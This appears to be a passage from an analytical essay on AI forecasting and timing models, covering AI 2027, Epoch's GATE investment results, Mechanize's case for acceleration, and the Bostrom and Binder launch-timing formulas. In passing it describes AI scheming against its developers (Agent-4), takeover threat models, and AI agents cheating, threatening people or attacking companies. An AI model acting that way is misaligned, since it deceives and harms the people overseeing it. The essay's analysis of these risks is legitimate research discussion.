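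Kokotajlo defended the plan in an interview in late July 2026. The interviewers' summary, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), says that he expects superintelligence to be probably only a few years away. Rodriguez and Cox, writing about the same interview, report that the group puts the chance of something like Plan A at 5–20%. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo estimates roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together these figures imply only a 4–17% chance that the world follows such a plan and comes through it safely. (It might also come through safely in some other way.)

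Readers can learn more about the group's expectations from those estimates than from the earlier story's two endings, although the estimates are judgements too. According to Rodriguez and Cox, GDP in Plan A grows by about 85% a year in 2032–33, which would double output in less than 14 months. Growth that fast would count as explosive in most economic models, yet it happens in a story about holding AI back. A growth rate alone therefore does not show whether people chose to race or to slow down.

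### Borrowed precision

In 2025, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published a chart with a line for human extinction alongside ordinary paths of economic growth. The ordinary paths are extrapolated from past data. The extinction line must reach zero because nobody would be left to earn an income, but the date when it does so isn't based on any data or equation. Putting it on the same axes can make it look like the same kind of forecast.

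The same objection applies more strongly to AI 2027, because it contains so many numbers. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses 6% of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3. In July, 25% of Americans approve of the company and 60% disapprove. The compute forecast explains how the team arrived at figures like the number of copies, while the approval ratings are details of the story. The figures look equally exact, so a reader who finds the chip calculations careful may trust the vote and the takeover more than those calculations justify.

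Inference Magazine's review, *AI 2027*, recommends reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to win readers over to its writers' apocalyptic outlook. The review bases its praise for the forecast on the team's record of predicting capabilities, especially Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario about the years up to 2026.

That record is impressive, but it covers only part of what the newer story predicts. In his 2021 scenario, Kokotajlo correctly predicted AI that reasons step by step in text, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping American export controls on AI chips. The export controls were a political decision rather than a technical development, but none of these successes concerns what goals a superhuman AI would have or whether it could deceive its developers. In 2026 Alexander cited the rapid spread of coding agents as another successful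 prediction, which supports the first half of the story but has little bearing on its ending.

The team replies that it is useless to argue with vague claims about the future. Critics can correct a scenario with definite numbers, and people can check years later who was right. Trying to be concrete also made the team notice questions it would otherwise have missed. *AI 2027* warns readers that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than afterwards, and warns them again just before the vote. By then the team is guessing the strategy of systems more capable than people, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

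This is a good defence of checkable numbers, such as test scores and the size of training runs. It is weaker for the endings, which are as hard to score as any other forecast of extinction. The warnings help, but they are easy to miss among the many expandable notes, and the text after them is just as detailed as the text before.

### Paired endings and vivid details

Presenting the two endings as a choice between two buttons may also lead readers to think the odds are about even, especially when the committee splits 6–4 both times. The story leaves out the possibility that OpenBrain races and is lucky enough to have AI that cares about people, and the possibility that it slows down and fails anyway.

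Lifland answers in the AXRP interview that a single ending would also have misled people, because the team worried it would seem more certain of disaster than it was. The team also wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions might lead there. These are sensible reasons for writing a second ending, but they don't explain why the story leaves out the odds. Lifland mentions that the authors disagree about the exact chance that things go well in the slowdown, but the team could have printed the range of their estimates.

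Vivid detail may be the hardest problem to avoid. Each added detail makes a story less likely, because one more thing has to be true. If a story contains ten independent details, each 80% likely, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Yet people often find a detailed story more convincing than a bare claim. Lifland says the team chose to write a scenario partly because it feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument. That feeling helps get people's attention, but it isn't evidence that the scenario will happen.

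He also describes an opposite error. If there is a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens, a writer who always chooses the most likely event will never include anything extraordinary. But the chance of at least one such event over the five years from mid-2025 to mid-2030 is 84%, so a story without any is unlikely. Lifland suspects that the team included too few strange events. He concedes that adding more would have given critics more to attack, and that any particular one would probably not have happened.

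A story can therefore be almost certainly wrong in its details and roughly right about where events lead. Lifland thinks the outcome is "overdetermined" once misaligned systems run everything and everyone defers to them, and that the biological weapon is just one way it might happen. If he is right, a critic who shows that this weapon would not work has not shown that people would survive. But the scene with the weapon doesn't support the claim, which has to rest on arguments that AI will be misaligned, that people will hand over control to it, and that it will have a reason to kill them.

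### What to tell the reader

A reader can separate the calculated parts of such a story from the invented ones only by knowing where each number comes from and whether the team calculated it before or after writing the scene. A date should be labeled as a median or a mode, because the two can be years apart, as Lifland's median for a superhuman coder shows.

Readers also need to know where the forecasts stop. AI 2027 bases its story through 2026 on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It bases the story through 2027 on a much less certain estimate of how fast AI speeds up its own research. Neither kind of forecast covers the discovery of Agent-4's scheming, the vote, or the success of the new alignment methods. The website already colours the race ending red and could mark invented numbers in a similar way.

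The most useful addition at the point where the story splits would be four probabilities: that the AI is misaligned, that its developers catch it, that they slow down, and that slowing down works. These would be guesses, but a reader who disagreed with one could replace it and recalculate the risk.

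## Advice to invest and accelerate from models without catastrophe

A growth forecast becomes advice when someone compares it with what people are doing now. In June 2025, Epoch AI compared investment in its *GATE* model with actual investment in AI. The model's planner invested so much more than real companies that Potlogea and Ho (2025) suggested in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the world was probably underinvesting in AI.

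### An optimum of $25 trillion

With GATE's default settings, the optimal investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. That is fifty times the $500 billion committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. Potlogea and Ho attribute this largely to wages. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and full automation would let AI capture much of that value. Investing $25 trillion, or half a year of wages, would therefore roughly pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by six months.

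They don't take the numbers literally. The same default settings give growth of 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely. Benzell and Fradkin (2025), two economists who reviewed the model in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, put the chance of such growth at around one in a thousand. Benzell also tried the most pessimistic settings that the online version accepts and still got 10% growth in 2030.

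Epoch tested whether its add-ons would close the gap with real investment. The research spillover add-on barely changed first-year investment, even at a setting where the planner sees only a tenth of its research spending. Epoch then also made the planner uncertain, with even odds that AI would never automate more than 30% of tasks. Together the two add-ons lowered first-year investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far above the actual level.

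Potlogea and Ho offer several reasons why real investors spend so much less. Companies may capture only part of the benefit, or expect regulation and punitive taxes. Investors may be following the crowd, or they may see mistakes in GATE that its builders missed. Potlogea and Ho don't list fear of a catastrophe. They conclude that the simulations are at least some evidence that current investment is "suboptimally low", and add in brackets that this needs to be weighed against "the negative externalities from AI development". They don't weigh the two, and GATE has no quantity that would help them do so.

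Even without catastrophe, investment could be too high. Benzell points out that competing companies duplicate one another's training runs, so he would divide GATE's training figures by five, for the five leading labs. He compares the race to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only one wins, so the bids can add up to more than the prize is worth. Fradkin guesses that underinvestment is the larger problem, because developers of a general-purpose technology capture so little of its value. GATE can't be used to settle the disagreement, because its planner has no rivals.

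### Why every restriction looks costly

The GATE paper suggests that users try out policies, such as a cap on the largest training run or a tax on chips. Anyone can predict what a cap will do to welfare before running the simulation. The planner has already picked the best of all possible plans, and the cap removes some of them:

highest welfare under the cap ≤ highest welfare without it

If the cap rules out the planner's chosen plan and no other plan is equally good, welfare falls. A tax on chips also lowers welfare, even if the government hands all the money back, because it pushes the planner towards a plan it had already rejected. Compulsory testing that delays AI by six months lowers welfare too, as does a rule that a tenth of all compute must go to safety research. Welfare in GATE depends only on consumption, so none of these policies can raise it.

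A policy could help only in the research add-on, where a subsidy could correct the planner's underinvestment. The paper mentions that the same setting can also represent overinvestment, but the harm would then be wasted money.

A government could still use these simulations to estimate what a restriction would cost. At 23% growth, for example, delaying the boom by a year would cost about $24 trillion of output in the first year alone. But this is not the net cost, because it leaves out the benefit of any reduction in extinction risk. That benefit can be roughly estimated from Jones's valuation of life, under which a year of life is worth six years of consumption. With log utility, the delay costs people the equivalent of 23% of a year's consumption in every later year, while each percentage point of extinction risk that it removes is worth at least 6%. The delay is therefore worthwhile if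 it lowers the risk by 3.8 percentage points, and perhaps by much less, because life becomes more valuable as people get richer.

### The hazard that reverses the advice

The same arithmetic works for a danger that recurs every year. Under Jones's stopping rule, AI is worth running only while the hazard is below growth divided by the value of a year of life, which is v in his notation:

δ < g/v = 23%/6 ≈ 3.8% a year

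If the hazard is above that limit, the advice changes from proceeding to leaving the AI off. The limit also falls as growth makes people richer, at a rate that depends on their risk aversion, γ.

| Years of 23% growth so far | Highest acceptable hazard, log utility | Highest acceptable hazard, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| 3 | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 1.1% |

Most published estimates of the danger are too low to reverse the advice at the start. Hubinger's, at about 1.1% a year, is well below the limit at which the advice would reverse, though a planner with γ = 2 would stop after about five years. Williams's is far above the limit. A lower growth forecast reduces the limit, so more of the estimates exceed it. With all three of GATE's adjustments, for spillovers, uncertainty and workers who cannot change jobs, growth is 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks,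 and the limit is 2% a year. Across the range of growth rates in the announcement of *GATE*, the limit varies from 1% to 10% a year.

These limits are only illustrations, because the two models make incompatible assumptions. In Jones's model, each year of risk brings a year of growth in consumption, whereas GATE's planner gives up a large share of consumption before AI produces much. Jones also takes the growth rate as given, but in GATE it results from investment. A planner who feared extinction would invest differently, so the 23% would no longer be the right number to put into the rule.

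GATE also has no meaningful value for being alive. With log utility, v is the logarithm of consumption, so it depends on the unit of consumption. For someone who consumes $10,000 a year, v is 9.2 if consumption is measured in dollars and 2.3 if it is measured in thousands of dollars. The highest acceptable hazard would be 2.5% in the first case and 10% in the second. A modeller who added a hazard would therefore have to set the value of life separately. They would also have to decide whether the danger comes from training larger systems, using them, or both.

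Epoch thanked Jones for his feedback on GATE, and Benzell and Fradkin list both of his papers on extinction risk beside their review. People who work on these questions know both growth models and models of extinction risk, but nobody has yet made the $25 trillion investment figure depend on the risk of catastrophe.

### The case for going faster

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote GATE, founded the start-up Mechanize with Matthew Barnett to build simulated workplaces for AI. Their reasons for speeding up AI don't depend on GATE's figures. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues that technologies appear soon after they become possible, whatever anyone intends. In 1886, for example, an American and a Frenchman independently discovered the same process for making aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for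 nearly identical telephones on the same day.

The essay also argues that societies can restrict a technology that has good substitutes, which is why the United States could nearly stop building nuclear power stations. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. The three founders expect AI to resemble the weapons, because a country that refused it would quickly fall behind. They also welcome full automation, which they think would bring great abundance and medical cures that could extend billions of lives. If they are right, each month of delay would mean deaths that AI might have prevented.

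The argument that AI is inevitable doesn't settle when it should arrive. The founders accept that governments may be able to delay or regulate such a technology, even if they can't prevent it forever. Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people can also deliberately develop some technologies before others. A society that expected to get powerful AI eventually could still try to develop good methods of control first.

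The October essay says that the benefits of automating all work will probably far exceed the costs, but it does not discuss extinction or loss of control. The founders addressed these dangers a month later in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a reply to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI would almost certainly kill everyone.

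Barnett and colleagues find the evidence that AI systems will develop alien goals very weak. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI system to evolution, which produced people with desires that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution could shape the brain only indirectly, through genes, while training adjusts every connection in a neural network. They think training is more like raising a child, whose values usually reflect what the adults taught. They also observe that when AI systems cheat or threaten people, they behave like bad humans and show no sign of alien goals.

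Barnett and colleagues' other main argument is that developers can make AI safe the way engineers made cars and aeroplanes safe, by releasing versions, finding faults and correcting them. Yudkowsky and Soares say this stops working once AI is strong enough to kill everyone, so developers have only one try. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period before that, when AI can resist control in some situations but can't take over the world. They compare such systems to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity.

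The events of 2026 support this argument in one respect, because developers tightened their controls after AI agents attacked real companies. But repeated correction takes time, and acceleration leaves less of it. The essay's example, the improvement in obedience from GPT-1 to GPT-5, took about seven years. If another improvement of that size took one year, developers would have far fewer chances to find a fault before the next system arrived. In *You Better Mechanize*, Zvi Mowshowitz says the founders expect the problems to be remarkably easy and no harder if AI speeds up. He also says they think AGI is relatively far away, which would leave more time for corrections.

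Critics can challenge advice from people who judge the danger small in a way they can't challenge a growth model, by disputing the advisers' claims about training and the length of the period in between. The founders give no probability of catastrophe, but by Jones's rule they wouldn't need an especially low one. At 23% growth, a hazard of 2% a year would still favour starting.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

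Some people accept a large risk of catastrophe and still oppose long delays. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

Bostrom counts only people alive today. They have about 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence went well and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, he estimates that they would live another 1,400 years. Launching it now instead of never lengthens their lives on average if

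(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The launch is worthwhile at any risk below 97%.

That figure depends heavily on how people value years in the distant future. Discounting future years at 3%, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, lowers it from 97% to 44%. If AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. With γ = 2, Jones's limit is lower still, at about 30%, because AI in his model halves mortality instead of nearly ending it.

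Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Waiting exposes everyone to ordinary mortality, m₀, which is 1/40 or 2.5% a year. After a successful launch, mortality falls to m₁, or 1/1,400. Safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe p at a rate r, so another year of waiting lowers it by about r × p. The best moment to launch comes when this gain no longer exceeds the cost of waiting, and his formula implies that the risk at that moment is

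p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a p of about 19%, regardless of how dangerous AI was at the start. A higher initial risk means a longer wait before taking the same final risk.

| Initial risk | Safety work removes 1% of the risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | wait 7 months |
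| 20% | launch now | wait 8 months | wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | wait 9.4 years | wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | wait 14 years | wait 14 years | wait 4.6 years |

The longest delays are justified when safety work advances at a moderate rate. If it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a long wait is unnecessary. With an initial risk of 80% and safety progress of 3% a year, the wait is about 20 years.

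Individuals also differ widely from the average. With safety progress of 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live would want to launch once the risk had fallen to 48%, while someone with 60 years left would wait until it had fallen to 13%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off, many of them old or ill, favours an earlier launch.

### A pause at the end

In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time until developers can build superintelligence from any pause before they put it to full use. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them. Very rapid progress might last for weeks or months, and fairly rapid progress for about another year. The best plan, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is often to reach this point quickly and then pause for months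 or a few years. Sometimes it is better to speed up the earlier stage so that the useful pause can begin sooner.

Testing works better than a pause of fixed length. In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers run a new test each time they have cut its risk by a fifth. A good plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to delay the launch when the system fails a test.

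Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, or push the work towards less careful developers and the military. If chips and algorithms kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance in a sudden jump once the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. GATE includes none of these risks, so it could understate the harm from a badly designed pause, although it also leaves out the benefits of a good one.

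The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent. Many of Bostrom's results do recommend launching earlier than developers otherwise would. But Bostrom also supports a pause when commercial pressure to launch would be strongest, and he concedes that a leading developer is currently only a few months ahead. A pause that used up that whole lead might be shorter than his model recommends.

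### Counting future generations

According to the introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom originally planned a second analysis to find the timing that minimises existential risk, but left it for future work that "might never get done". For someone who cares about all future generations, the main drawback of waiting is the risk that something else destroys humanity in the meantime, rather than the deaths of people alive today.

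*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-off risk of launching AGI with the background risks that continue until launch. In this model, people should wait while another year of safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by more than the yearly background risk. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, a successful launch would end them, and safety work again removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year. It is then best to launch once the AI risk falls to about 0.9%. If it starts at 50%, that takes 38 years, compared with 9.4 years when only existing people count.

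A higher background risk justifies an earlier launch. If the background risk is 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk from launching rises to about 4.5%. Binder was surprised at how easily taking a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also worried that selfish people would accept higher risks, as Bostrom's later results suggest. Sharing safety techniques with them, he feared, might therefore not always reduce the danger.

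McAleese (2022) similarly concludes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that delay tends to reduce the total danger when AI is risky compared with the other dangers it could remove, such as engineered pandemics, and tends to increase it when those other dangers are larger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster growth can shorten a dangerous period, which also favours speed under some conditions. Adding catastrophe to a model can therefore support either delay or acceleration. The result depends mainly on three factors that GATE omits: how quickly safety improves during a delay, what else threatens people in the meantime, and whether future generations count.

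### Who has used these results

Epoch names policymakers among GATE's intended users, and Benzell and Fradkin discuss it as a possible tool for government planners. No government, investor or AI company appears to have said publicly that it based a decision on GATE's investment results. The Stargate commitment came before GATE, so the model can't have prompted it. Investors and AI companies may use similar models privately, and they would have little reason to publish them.

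Mechanize is the closest documented link between GATE and a business, but the overlap in people does not show that the simulations led to the company. Its founders' essays argue from the history of technology and the benefits of automation, and cite no growth model. Erdil and Besiroglu may have helped build GATE because they already expected AI to transform the economy.

So far these results have mostly influenced public debate, where people tend to repeat them without their conditions. Clark (2026) summarised Bostrom's paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". In a line below the heading, he added that slowing down might make sense at the very end. Bostrom himself concludes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so at least one person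 with influence over the pace of AI has read the paper, though his summary does not show that it changed any decision there.
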